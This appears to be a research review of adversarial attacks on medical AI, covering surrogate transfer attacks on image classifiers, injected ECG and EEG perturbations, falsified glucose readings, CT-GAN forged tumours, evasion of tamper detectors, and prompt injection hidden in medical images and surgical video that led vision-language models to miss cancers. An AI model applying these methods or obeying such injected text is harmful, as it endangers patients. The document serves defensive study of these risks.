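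Finlayson and colleagues also tested a visible patch designed to work on any image, so the attacker doesn't need to see the patient's image in advance. Patches designed on a surrogate cut accuracy to between 1.37% and 9.7%, while patches taken from ordinary medical images left it between 67.5% and 92.1%. On moles, the patch designed on the surrogate was far more damaging than the invisible noise designed on it. An attacker who doesn't mind leaving a visible mark therefore needs the parameters less.

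These were laboratory attacks on files. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found an attack this sophisticated in health care. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), published alongside that article to answer critics, Finlayson called the imaging scenario hypothetical because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers to approve claims or products.

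### How closely must the surrogate resemble the target?

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested attacks using surrogates that were less like the target. Their attacker could alter images but not read the weights or query the model. They used 88,702 retinal photographs, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 small images of lymph-node tissue, some of which contained cancer that had spread from the breast. They split the patients in each training set in half so that they could train the surrogate and the target on different people. They also varied the architecture, using two common designs, and the starting parameters, which were either learned from ImageNet ("pretrained") or random ("from scratch").

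The attacks changed each pixel's value by at most 1% of its full range. Bortsova and colleagues chose this limit because the changes still looked subtle to them. They measured the results by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means the model ranks every diseased case below every healthy one.

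| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretrained target, no attack** | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pretrained surrogate, same architecture, same data | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pretrained surrogate, different architecture, same data | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **Target trained from scratch, no attack** | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Surrogate from scratch, same architecture, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
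| Surrogate from scratch, same architecture, other patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Surrogate from scratch, different architecture, other patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Surrogate from scratch, different architecture, half as many other patients | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

As a control, Bortsova and colleagues randomly shuffled the attack's changes across each image. The AUC then fell by at most 0.01, so the damage came from the pattern of the changes and not from the amount of noise.

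Shared pretraining had the largest effect. Two retinal models both pretrained on ImageNet were so alike that an attack on one completely defeated the other, and it still did great damage when their architectures differed. If only the target was pretrained, its AUC stayed at 0.80. On lymph nodes, where pretraining had not improved the model, it made attacks transfer less well. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how much a model retains of what it learned from everyday photographs.

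Keeping the training data private offered some protection. The retinal model's AUC under attack was 0.44 when the attacker's surrogate model was trained on the same patients and 0.56 when it was trained on different patients from the same collection. A real outsider's data would probably differ more. When the surrogate had a different architecture and was trained on half as many patients, the attack barely worked on retinal photographs.

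A hospital with few images has to choose between accuracy and resistance to attack. Bortsova and colleagues trained retinal models on a tenth of the target's usual data. The model trained from scratch was almost immune to attack, with its AUC falling only from 0.61 to 0.60, but it was a poor model. An attack from a pretrained surrogate with the same architecture reduced the pretrained model's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13.

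These results bear on a dispute about whether medical models are unusually fragile. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, found that medical models can be more vulnerable than models of everyday photographs, although simple detectors could spot the attacks. Bortsova and colleagues objected that this conclusion came from white-box tests. They found that without the parameters, the changes became visible before the attack became very effective, so medical systems "may not be very easy to attack". That conclusion fits the models they trained from scratch, but not their pretrained retinal models, which failed completely while the changes were still subtle.

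A larger comparison, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026), gives only weak evidence that surrogates work nearly as well as the real parameters. It tested seven attacks on seven networks with four sets of medical images. Repeated-step attacks succeeded at least 97.7% of the time with the target's own parameters and about 81% of the time with a single surrogate. An attack that combined several surrogates reached 92.3%, but it drew on every network in the same family, which would include the target itself, so this is not a true black-box result. The networks had also been trained only on ImageNet, not on medical images, so they were not working diagnostic models.

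### Medical models that read images and text

Newer diagnostic models take an image and a question and write their findings in words. Ghosh and colleagues built an attack on them called MedFocusLeak. It needs no access to the target's parameters and relies on four published versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. The attack changes only the scan's background, outside the diseased area. It adjusts the background until CLIP associates it with a false but plausible diagnosis, and tries to draw the diagnostic model's attention to the background.

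The attack was tested on 1,000 images, including X-rays, skin photographs, mammograms and MRI scans, with six target models. Two were general models with published weights, two were specialised medical models, and two were closed commercial models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4 compared the findings for each image before and after the attack, and gave higher scores when the diagnosis had changed more but was still plausible for that type of scan.

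| Target model | Range of scores across the four image types |
|---|---|
| InternVL and Qwen2.5-VL (general, published) | 0.71–0.87 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision (medical) | 0.29–0.93 |
| MedVLM-R1 (medical) | 0.38–0.44 |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (commercial) | 0.43–0.51 |

The attack thus changed what even closed models wrote, though less than it changed the output of the published general models. On GPT-5, MedFocusLeak scored between 0.46 and 0.51, a modest improvement over the best earlier attack, which scored between 0.37 and 0.43 on the same image types. Ghosh and colleagues write that their attack scored nearly double its best rival on GPT-5 on a combined measure of success and image quality, but their results table gives that rival a much higher score than their text does.

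The judge was rating how far the text had moved, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the diagnoses were wrong. Three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, also reviewed 30 altered images of each type. They rated the harm done by the false text at 3.94 out of 5, and image quality at 3.5 on a scale where 3 means the changes are noticeable and 5 means nobody could tell the images apart. The attack could change a pixel by about 6% of its range, six times as much as Bortsova and colleagues allowed, so it's not surprising that the interns could often see something. The results are reasonable evidence that attacks transfer to closed medical models, but there was no white-box attack for comparison, so they can't show how much more an attacker would gain from the parameters.

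### Published weights and the limits of secrecy

Many developers now start from a model whose parameters anyone can download. In pathology, for example, they often train a small classifier on top of a foundation model, a large network that turns an image of tissue into a list of features. The developer can keep the classifier secret, but most of the system's parameters are in the public foundation model.

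Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, tested how much an attacker can do with the public part alone. Without using the classifier on top, they searched for a single noise pattern that would scramble the features of UNI2-h, a published foundation model, on any image. The search needed 900 images and took about 13 minutes on one high-end consumer graphics card. When added to images not used in the search, the pattern cut accuracy to 12.27% in a task with nine tissue types, where random guessing would score about 11%. Keeping the classifier secret gave almost no protection because the features that reached it were already useless.

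The same pattern also reduced accuracy in models it was not designed for, from 97.23% to 25.52% with the foundation model Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% with another, Prov-GigaPath. Random noise of the same strength had hardly any effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that even proprietary diagnostic systems are at risk from attackers who have no access to them. Their experiments don't fully support this, because all seven models they tested were public and had the same basic design, and the task was to name the type of tissue in a small image, which is only part of a diagnosis. On images from a different collection, accuracy fell by only about 20%.

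They also measured how much an attacker gains by seeing the patient's image. When they used the full model and its classifier to design a separate pattern for each image, accuracy on those images fell from 97.37% to zero. The same patterns left accuracy at 95% on other images. An attacker who wants to change one patient's result therefore gains a great deal from reading that patient's data as well as the parameters. The universal pattern needs neither the image nor the classifier, but it mostly just makes the model fail and gives the attacker little control over which wrong answer it produces.

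In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues noted that nearly all of the most successful medical image models came from a small set of pretrained networks, which would make it easier to build attacks that transfer between models. They also expected developers to publish their architectures, because doctors and regulators want to examine how a diagnostic tool works.

Bortsova and colleagues nevertheless advise developers of systems that someone might want to manipulate to withhold the architecture, the starting weights and the details of the training data, but to publish how they tested the model. They also suggest using fewer standard components. They offer both measures only as additions to other defences, and using fewer standard components can worsen performance. Without ImageNet training, their retinal model's AUC on unmanipulated images would have been 0.08 lower, whether or not anyone ever attacked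 it.

Their results suggest that secrecy helps most when a developer has trained an unusual model from scratch on private data. It helps much less when the model is a fine-tuned copy of a public one, since the attacker can download the original and use it as a surrogate. Secrecy is also hard to restore after a leak, because the developer cannot take back a copied file and would have to train a substantially different model. An attacker with a perfect copy still has to get the calculated change into the patient's signal, and electrodes, filters and scanners limit which changes are possible.

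## How can a measured signal be altered before it reaches the model?

A reading passes through several devices between the patient and the model, and an attacker who can write to any of them can change it. The device the attacker uses determines which changes are possible, how many patients they affect, and whether the attacker must act during the recording.

### Entry points along the path

*Adversarial Attacks to Machine Learning-Based Smart Healthcare Systems* (Newaz, Haque and colleagues, 2020) describes much the same route as the Finnish study for data from wearable and bedside devices, but with a database between the phone and the computer that runs the model. Scans instead go from a workstation beside the scanner to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a central store from which radiologists retrieve them.

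| Point on the path | What write access permits | Patients affected |
|---|---|---|
| Body and electrode | Moving the electrode, or adding a small voltage to the heart's own | The wearer |
| Sensor | Altering the signal before or while the device turns it into numbers | Everyone who uses that device |
| Wireless link | Replacing readings on their way to the phone | The patient whose link the attacker intercepts |
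| Phone or gateway | Changing readings from several sensors, and any meals or doses the patient has typed in | The phone's owner, or everyone whose devices report to a shared gateway |
| Image store | Reworking or replacing whole scans | Potentially every patient the hospital scans |

An attacker may be able to disturb a sensor without touching it. Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, cite research on infrared light that interferes with the type of camera some systems use to measure heart and breathing rates. They also cite a finding that radio emissions from mobile phones make home glucose meters less accurate. Such interference may spoil a reading without giving the attacker much control over the false value.

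The sensor may also be compromised before the patient sees it. In *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, a review of security for devices that connect to the brain, Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) warn that an attacker could add hidden circuits during manufacture, corrupt the built-in software or swap the device for an identical-looking counterfeit. Sometimes the weak point is a computer that comes with the sensor. Elnawawy and colleagues found no known flaws in a retinal camera that feeds an approved diagnostic program, but its maker supplied it with a computer running Windows 7, which has several known flaws.

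Most experiments alter stored data on a computer. This tests how a model responds to false readings, but not whether an attacker could get them to the model. For example, Newaz and colleagues used several public databases to simulate patients monitored by eight devices, and trained models to recognise 11 conditions, such as high blood pressure, exercise and a heart attack. Altering the readings lowered one model's accuracy by 32.27 percentage points, from 90.16%. Making a model give a particular false result was harder. The best attack succeeded 20.43% of the time, and an attacker with no knowledge of the model succeeded 8.22% of the time against a different model.

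### False beats in a live heart recording

To alter an ECG while the device is recording it, an attacker has to add a voltage to a heartbeat that hasn't finished yet. That leaves no time to calculate a separate change for each beat. Ono and colleagues therefore calculated a short waveform in advance, which they call an adversarial beat, and added copies of it to the live signal. The waveform had to meet several conditions:

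- It must get through the filter, so its frequencies have to lie in the range that the filter keeps.
- It must be low enough that the beat-cutting software doesn't mistake it for another heartbeat. Extra beats would make the classifier's errors unpredictable.
- It must work wherever it lands within a beat, because the hardware cannot place it exactly.
- It must work on every class of beat, because the attacker doesn't know which class comes next.
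- It must be shorter than a beat. Earlier attacks on stored ECGs used noise lasting roughly 5 to 30 seconds, during which a real patient might move or their heart rate might change.

Ono and colleagues expressed most of this as an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation, they looked for the waveform a that maximises

E[ log P(y_t | h + shift(a, s)) ] − λ Σ_f M(f) · |A(f)|

Here h is a heartbeat from the training set, s is a random sideways shift and y_t is the class the attacker wants. P is the probability the classifier gives to that class, and E is the average over heartbeats and shifts. This part of the formula favours a waveform that produces the false class on many beats and in many positions. The rest is a penalty, where A(f) is the strength of frequency f in the waveform, M(f) is 1 if the filter removes that frequency and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

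Ono and colleagues computed P with the target classifier itself, a white-box attack that required access to the classifier's parameters. All the success rates below are for an attacker who can both read those parameters and alter the signal.

The formula doesn't limit the waveform's height, so they added a cap and lowered it step by step, recalculating the waveform each time. When the success rate fell below a threshold, they raised the cap again and tried a smaller step. They produced one waveform to imitate class S and another to imitate class V, two of the classifier's classes of abnormal beat. The S waveform's height could be as low as 0.19 on a scale where a heartbeat runs from zero to one. The V waveform needed a height of 0.4, even after they accepted a lower success rate. Both are large compared with the 0.02 that Finlayson and colleagues allowed in their attack on medical images.

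In simulations that added the waveforms to recorded heartbeats at random positions, the S waveform succeeded 65.4% of the time and the V waveform 56.2%.

Ono and colleagues then tested the waveforms on laboratory hardware. They attached an electrode to the chest of one volunteer with no heart disorder, so every beat should have counted as normal. A computer monitored the signal for five seconds, estimated the rhythm and height of the beats, and sent out copies of the waveform scaled to match. An audio mixer added these to the volunteer's ECG before a converter turned the sum into numbers for the classifier. The researchers made ten two-minute recordings with each waveform, each containing 40 injections, and ten more with none.

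| Waveform | Success in simulation | False beats of that class, no injection | False beats of that class, 40 injections | Extra false beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 65.4% | 11.6 | 16.4 | about 5 |
| V | 56.2% | 0 | about 3 | about 3 |

On hardware, only about 12% of the S injections and 8% of the V injections produced the intended error. The extra S beats were fewer than the 11.6 beats per recording that the classifier mislabelled without an attack. The V result is clearer because there were no false V beats before the attack.

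Ono and colleagues suggest several causes for the drop. The hardware added its own noise. The computer matched the waveform's length to the average gap between beats over five seconds, so the length didn't fit every beat. When the waveform landed on a tall peak, it changed the height of the whole beat, which affects the rescaling that follows. Better equipment might fix some of these problems.

They argue that a fraudulent doctor would need only a few successes. A single S beat is usually harmless, but three or four in a row can be a sign of severe stress or heart failure. The experiment counted only single beats. If each injection had an independent 12% chance of success, three in a row would succeed about once in 580 tries. A heart beats roughly 100,000 times a day, so a long recording could contain many such runs, but the attacker would have to alter much of it and would be more likely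 to be discovered. Ono and colleagues expect an attacker without the parameters to do even worse.

An attacker who can edit a finished recording has a much easier task. In a review of attacks on signals from the body, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe a white-box experiment on stored ECGs from a personal heart monitor. The attack changed the model's diagnosis for 74% of the recordings it had originally classified correctly, and two specialists could not see the alterations. The attackers had each whole recording and could tailor the change to it.

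### Perturbations prepared in advance for brain recordings

The same timing problem affects attacks on the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity taken from the scalp. Much of the research on these attacks concerns brain-computer interfaces, which let people type or control a wheelchair with brain signals, but doctors also use EEG to diagnose seizures.

Early attacks calculated a change for each stretch of EEG. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (2019) points out that the attacker has to wait for the stretch to end before calculating the change, and by then it is too late to add it. Wu and colleagues list this among four practical obstacles. The other three are that the attacker needs a different change for each stretch, needs a different change for each electrode channel, and has to know exactly when each stretch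 begins.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations* deals with the delay by calculating a single template in advance, which the attacker can add to any stretch of signal as it arrives. It worked against three neural networks on three tasks, such as recognising which movement a person is imagining. Shorter templates covering fewer channels also worked, though they became less effective as they shrank, and the attacker could add them anywhere in a stretch without knowing when it began. The main experiments were white-box, but the templates also transferred to other models to some extent.

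Wu and colleagues describe a fixed perturbation, too small to notice, that made a seizure detector classify most seizure samples as normal. It was again calculated with full knowledge of the model. For a patient whose doctor relies on the detector, a missed seizure would be equivalent to the hidden arrhythmia in the ECG scenarios.

An attacker who knows how a system encodes information sometimes doesn't need the model's parameters. In one kind of brain-controlled keyboard, each letter flickers at its own rate, and the system identifies the letter the user is looking at by detecting that rate in the EEG. Researchers cited by Wu and colleagues added a simple square wave to the EEG at a different letter's rate, which changed the output to that letter almost every time. They didn't need to know when the user had started looking. Few diagnoses depend on a single frequency, so the method probably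 wouldn't work on most medical classifiers.

Wu and colleagues support the claim that an attacker could deliver such changes by citing research in which a tool intercepted and modified the Bluetooth data of a consumer EEG headset. The interception and the perturbations came from different studies, which together make the attack plausible but are weaker evidence than a single experiment that carried out the whole attack.

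### Glucose readings sent over a weak link

Elnawawy and colleagues consider an attacker who wants a diabetic patient to receive too much insulin. The patient wears a continuous glucose monitor, which sends a reading to a phone app every few minutes by Bluetooth. The app passes the readings to a cloud-hosted model that predicts the patient's glucose level 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The system then recommends a dose, and a pump may deliver it automatically. If the model wrongly predicts high glucose, the extra insulin can push the patient's real level dangerously low.

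Elnawawy and colleagues assume that the pump and the cloud server are secure. The attacker doesn't know the model's structure or parameters and cannot obtain its training data. The attacker can alter only the glucose readings, through a known weakness in Bluetooth. This is enough to change the dose, because the pump and server work as designed but use the false readings.

As in *ROAST*, the attacker can also read the phone, which here holds the patient's meals, recent insulin doses and finger-prick readings, and use these records to keep the false values believable. For example, a false glucose level of 200 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) would look normal after a large meal, but several hours later, after a dose of insulin, it might look like a sensor fault and the system might reject it. The attacker can wait for a suitable moment or choose a value that fits the record. Elnawawy and colleagues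 add that an attacker who could see the commands sent to the pump might succeed more often with smaller changes. An engineer who examined the phone or the pump separately might rate the leak as minor because it doesn't let anyone change a dose directly.

Elnawawy and colleagues tested the attack on recordings taken over eight weeks from six people with type 1 diabetes. They attacked a published model because the one inside the commercial app is confidential. A search tool altered only the glucose readings, keeping them between the threshold for high glucose (125 mg/dL for fasting patients, 180 mg/dL after a meal) and the highest value in the data (499 mg/dL). An attack succeeded if the model's prediction moved into the high range.

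| Patient's true glucose level | Success, fasting | Success, after a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.4–100% | 44.2–97.9% |
| Low | 72.4–100% | 28.0–100% |

The ranges run from the least to the most vulnerable of the six patients. Attacks on fasting patients succeeded more often because the readings did not have to change as much. Elnawawy and colleagues suspect that some patients were harder to attack because their longer histories had produced a better model, but did not test this.

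These rates are weak evidence of a flaw in the model, because the false readings were in the high range and predicting high glucose from them was often the correct inference. A doctor who saw the same readings would probably agree with the prediction. Such an input is a false measurement. It misstates the patient's condition, so even a correct interpretation of it leads to the wrong diagnosis. Creating one requires far less knowledge of the model than creating a perturbation that exploits the model's own errors.

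The attacker may need more than the description suggests, because the search tool ranked possible changes by their effect on the prediction. That requires either querying the model or having a good surrogate for it. The experiment was entirely simulated. Elnawawy and colleagues took the Bluetooth weakness from earlier research and did not break into a monitor or alter readings in a working app. When they wrote, nobody had reported a real attack on a glucose management system.

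### Cancers added to and removed from CT scans

An attacker has more freedom with a hospital's stored images than with a live signal, because they can rework an entire scan. They may not have much time, though, because a radiologist sometimes opens the scan as soon as it arrives. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, built a program that takes milliseconds to add lung cancer to a CT scan or remove it, with no manual editing.

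The program uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One produces fake images and the other classifies images as real or fake, so the fakes gradually improve. To alter a scan, the program cuts out a small cube of the image, blanks the centre and uses the trained network to fill the gap to match its surroundings. Mirsky and colleagues trained one version on large nodules, which are lumps that may be cancerous, and another on tiny harmless ones. All the training scans came from a free public collection, so the attacker needs no access to the hospital's diagnostic model, not even to query it.

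Mirsky and colleagues added cancers to 30 scans, removed cancers from 30 others and left 20 unaltered. They asked three radiologists to diagnose all 80 without telling them that some had been altered, and gave the same scans to an AI model that had won a $1 million competition for detecting lung cancer.

| Reader | Diagnosed the added cancer (of 30) | Missed the removed cancer (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
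| Radiologist with 2 years' experience | 29 | 28 |
| Radiologist with 5 years' experience | 30 | 27 |
| Radiologist with 7 years' experience | 30 | 26 |
| AI model | 30 | 26 |

On the 20 unaltered scans, the four readers made one mistake between them. Mirsky and colleagues write that the AI model misdiagnosed every patient whose scan was altered, but their detailed results show that it still found cancer in four of the 30 patients whose tumours they had tried to remove from the scans.

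Warning the radiologists helped only a little. In a second trial of 20 scans, they knew about the attack but still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added cancers and 87% of those with removed ones. These percentages are rough because the trial had only five scans of each type. Cruder forgeries were easier to detect. When the program simply pasted in pictures of real tumours, one radiologist identified all ten as fakes but also rejected three genuine scans.

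The altered scans are false measurements, like the glucose readings. The model and the radiologists both failed because the image contained convincing evidence of the wrong condition. A radiologist who checks the model's work against the same scan is therefore a poor safeguard.

Mirsky and colleagues tested whether an intruder could reach the scans in a working hospital, with the hospital's permission. At night, after cleaners had opened the doors, they took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between the CT scanner and the rest of the network. They then scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images, which crossed the network in readable form. Within ten minutes they had also collected the login details of more than 27 staff. The supplier of the hospital's image system, which had over 2,000 installations, told them that hospitals did not usually encrypt this traffic.

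An intruder at that position, or in the central store, could reach every scan, whereas an intruder on one radiologist's computer could reach only some. Attackers could also get in from outside. Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers exposed to the internet, and some patients bring their scans on discs.

The hospital test is the strongest evidence of real access in these studies, although it covered a single hospital several years ago. In a separate test, the radiologists read scans from the public collection. The two tests show that each half of the attack can work, but Mirsky and colleagues never put a forged cancer into a patient's record or waited for a doctor to act on it.

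### Instructions hidden in medical images

Models that take both images and text as input can also be misled by prompt injection, in which an attacker adds an instruction or false statement to the input and the model follows the instruction or treats the statement as true. The attacker needs write access to the image or the accompanying text, but does not need gradients or any knowledge of the model's parameters.

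Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested hidden instructions on images of 18 confirmed cancers. They used three images each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscopy and skin photography. The hidden instruction told the model to describe the organ as healthy. They put it in the text of the question, in the image or in another image shown beforehand. They made the writing in the images large and clear, faint or tiny. In total, they carried out 594 attacks on four models.

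| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint writing worked about as well as clear writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much less well on the two Claude models. Putting the instruction in an earlier image did less harm overall. Clusmann and colleagues also tried telling the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of the model check the answer. Only the ethical instruction helped, and only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it cut the share of successful attacks from 64.8% to 27.8%.

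The models missed many cancers even without an attack, so none of them was a dependable diagnostic tool. Every image showed a cancer, so the experiment also couldn't test whether an attacker could make a model report a cancer that wasn't there.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested false text placed either in the question given to the model or on the video. The experiment used 100 short surgical and endoscopic videos and eight tasks, such as spotting a polyp, detecting bleeding or noticing a surgical sponge left in the patient.

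| Model | Accuracy without an attack | False text in the question | False text throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

Text shown briefly reduced accuracy less than text that stayed on screen. When the text appeared only near the start of the video, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to 71%, and its output sometimes included a warning that the text didn't match the picture. The text misled GPT-o4-mini-high more easily, reducing its accuracy to 44%.

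Zhang and colleagues tested bleeding detection on ten clips with bleeding and ten without. A false statement that there was no bleeding made every model miss some real cases, and a false statement that there was bleeding made every model report some that didn't exist. On the clips without bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 70% to 3%. For GPT-o4-mini-high, text imitating ordinary device information on a surgical screen was as harmful as an obvious label. Asking the models to reason step by step made Qwen 2.5-VL more resistant but GPT-o4-mini-high less so. With so few clips, small differences between models may be due to chance, but the largest drops are unlikely to be.

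Newer models have replaced most of those in the two experiments, so the exact rates may no longer apply. In both experiments, the researchers simulated attacks by altering files and submitting them directly to the models. Clusmann and colleagues suggest that a real attacker could alter images at an outside clinic, on a disc or through a malicious browser extension on a doctor's computer. Zhang and colleagues think the most likely entry point in an operating theatre is the connection between the endoscopy equipment and the model. An attacker there might be able to change only the model's copy of the video. The surgeon's screen would then look normal, so the false text would not need to be hidden.

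## How much of the signal can an attacker change without being detected?

A hospital can check incoming data with a detector, a program that scores how suspicious each stretch of signal looks, or rely on clinicians to notice something odd. Whether a change gets past a detector depends more on the kind of change than on its size. In August 2026, Ugwuabonyi and Perkins released IoMT-SecAlarmBench, a benchmark of heart and pulse recordings. They found that an attacker could replace a fifth of a ten-second stretch with old signal without raising its suspicion score. Changes of similar length that pushed the signal out of its plausible range usually triggered the detectors.

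### A benchmark that keeps the original signal

The benchmark uses 627 intensive-care recordings, each about five minutes long. Each contains an ECG and a photoplethysmogram, a pulse signal measured by shining light into the skin. In every recording, a bedside monitor had raised an alarm for a life-threatening heart rhythm. Experts had judged 231 of these alarms true and 396 false.

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins cut the recordings into ten-second windows and took 1,173 clean windows from before the alarms. For each type of attacker, they made 33 to 38 altered copies of every window. Because they kept the originals, they could check whether an alarm would have sounded without the attack, which a recording of a real attack couldn't show. Most of the alterations were of these kinds:

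- Replay: the attacker replaces two seconds of signal with an earlier piece from the same patient or from someone else. The values are genuine, but they don't describe this patient now.
- Crafted false data: the attacker adds a brief spike, a frozen value, a slow drift or a constant offset, and keeps the result within a plausible range. For the ECG, that range is five standard deviations either side of the window's average, and for the pulse it is four.
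- Out-of-range values: the attacker pushes the signal beyond that range.

The weakest attacker controls one channel, for instance through a separate pulse sensor. A stronger one controls both channels but alters each independently. The strongest alters both consistently, for example by replaying the same two seconds of ECG and pulse. This attacker can also make the heart seem to beat slower or faster by stretching or squeezing four seconds of both signals by a factor of up to 1.35.

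Six general-purpose detectors then scored the windows. They were trained only on normal windows, so they should give a high score to anything unusual. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins measured the detectors by AUROC, which is the same as the AUC used for the image attacks. An AUROC of 0.5 means that a detector is no better than chance at telling an altered window from a clean one. The figures below compare altered windows only with the clean windows they came from.

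| Attack | AUROC, range across six detectors |
|---|---|
| Pulse channel only, all alterations | 0.72–0.83 |
| Both channels independently, all alterations | 0.78–0.89 |
| Both channels consistently, all alterations | 0.74–0.85 |
| Replay of the pulse channel only | 0.49–0.55 |
| Consistent replay of both channels | 0.50–0.55 |
| Consistent heart-rate warping | 0.49–0.54 |

An attacker who alters a second channel independently of the first is easier to detect, because both signals now look strange. Altering the two consistently with each other removes some of that disadvantage. Consistency made no difference for replay, because replaying the pulse alone was already undetectable. The detectors evidently made little use of the mismatch between the two channels.

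Ugwuabonyi and Perkins therefore built a seventh detector to look for that mismatch. It compares the heart rate with the pulse rate and checks that a pulse follows each heartbeat within 80 to 600 milliseconds. It scored only 0.56 on replays of the pulse channel. Beat timing in intensive-care patients varies so much over ten seconds that a two-second replay doesn't stand out.

A working detector also needs a threshold, and a lower threshold catches more attacks but gives more false warnings. With thresholds meant to flag 10% of normal windows, the six detectors caught 89–98% of sustained out-of-range attacks, 38–68% of sustained attacks within the plausible range, and at most 20% of replays. Even half that rate of false warnings would be hard to tolerate, because a detector that checked a new window every ten seconds and wrongly flagged 5% of them would give about 430 false warnings per patient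 per day.

Ugwuabonyi and Perkins fixed every attack in advance, so the attackers didn't adapt to the detectors, and none could query a detector or see its scores. Replay and warping succeeded anyway, so an attacker who can read and replace the signal may not need to know anything about the defence. The researchers didn't tune the detectors either, and better ones might catch more attacks.

### How an agreement rule gives one channel a veto

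An undetected change matters only if it alters what the clinic does. Very short spikes were also hard to detect, but they rarely changed an alarm because the alarm rules look at several beats in a row. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins used published rules for three alarms, which go off when there is no beat for four seconds, when the rate is below 40 beats a minute for five beats, or when it is above 140 for 17 beats.

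Two simple monitors applied these rules. One used only the ECG. The other sounded an alarm only if the ECG and the pulse both met the rule for it, which is a common way to reduce false alarms. The ECG-only monitor repeated 40–52% of the false alarms, depending on the type, and requiring agreement cut this to 0–20%. It also cut the share of real emergencies caught from 82–88% to 20–65%, partly because pulses are hard to pick out when the heart is racing.

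The rule also makes the monitor vulnerable to tampering, because an attacker who controls one channel can suppress any real alarm. If the attacker makes that channel look safe, the channels disagree and the monitor does not sound an alarm. The attacker would have to make both channels look dangerous to create a false alarm.

| Attack on the monitor that requires agreement | Alarms silenced | False alarms created |
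|---|---|---|
| Replay, ECG only | 26% | 0.2% |
| Replay, pulse only | 38% | 0.6% |
| Replay, both channels consistently | 48% | 0.7% |
| Heart-rate warping, both channels | 24% | 3.1% |
| Out-of-range values, pulse only | 45% | 5.5% |
| Out-of-range values, both channels consistently | 28% | 37% |

The first column of percentages covers alarms that the monitor would have raised on the original signal in recordings with a true alarm. Only 47 clean windows qualified, so the figures are rough, and the monitor is a reference design rather than a commercial product. The results still fit the rule. An attacker who controls one channel can silence many alarms, but needs both channels to create many. Consistent replay is the most worrying case because it silenced almost half the alarms and the detectors did no better than chance.

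Other alarm rules have different weaknesses. A monitor that uses only the ECG is unaffected by a false pulse signal, but replaying the ECG silenced 36% of its alarms. If a monitor sounded whenever either channel looked dangerous, one channel could no longer suppress an alarm, but an attacker who controlled one channel could set off alarms at will. This rule would also bring back the false alarms that the agreement rule was meant to remove.

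### Mistaking an emergency for an attack

After an alarm, staff need to know whether the patient is deteriorating, a sensor has failed or somebody has falsified the data. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins trained a classifier on labelled examples of all three. It scored 0.97 out of 1 on attacks by F1, which combines the share of attacks it finds with the share of its attack labels that are correct. But it recognised only two of the 92 windows that contained a real emergency, labelling 71 as attacks and 19 as sensor faults.

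Both results are possible because the test contained thousands of attacks. Misclassifying 71 emergencies as attacks barely lowers the attack score, though it would be disastrous for the patients. Emergencies were also scarce in training, since the whole benchmark contained only 622 emergency windows. Emergencies and attacks both make the signal abnormal, and a classifier trained mostly on attacks may learn to label anything abnormal as an attack.

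The scarcity of emergencies in the training data doesn't fully explain the low F1 score for emergencies. Cutting the training emergencies into more, overlapping windows raised the score only to 0.22, or to 0.27 with a further adjustment. Matching the position of attacks and emergencies within the recordings didn't help.

In a hospital, emergencies would greatly outnumber attacks. If there were a thousand emergency windows for each attack, a classifier that mislabels 77% of emergencies as attacks would produce about 770 false attack labels for every correct one. Staff who trusted these labels would dismiss real emergencies as tampering. They might learn to ignore the labels instead, but then the classifier would be of no use to them.

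### Detectors tested on attackers who ignore them

Other researchers have reported better detectors, but mostly against attackers who don't try to avoid them. An attacker who knows about a detector can aim for two things at once. In the notation used earlier, such an attacker looks for the altered signal x′ that maximises

L(f_θ(x′), y) − λ · s(x′)

where L is the model's error, s is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. If the detector is a neural network and the attacker has its parameters, the gradient method that finds errors in the model can also lower the suspicion score.

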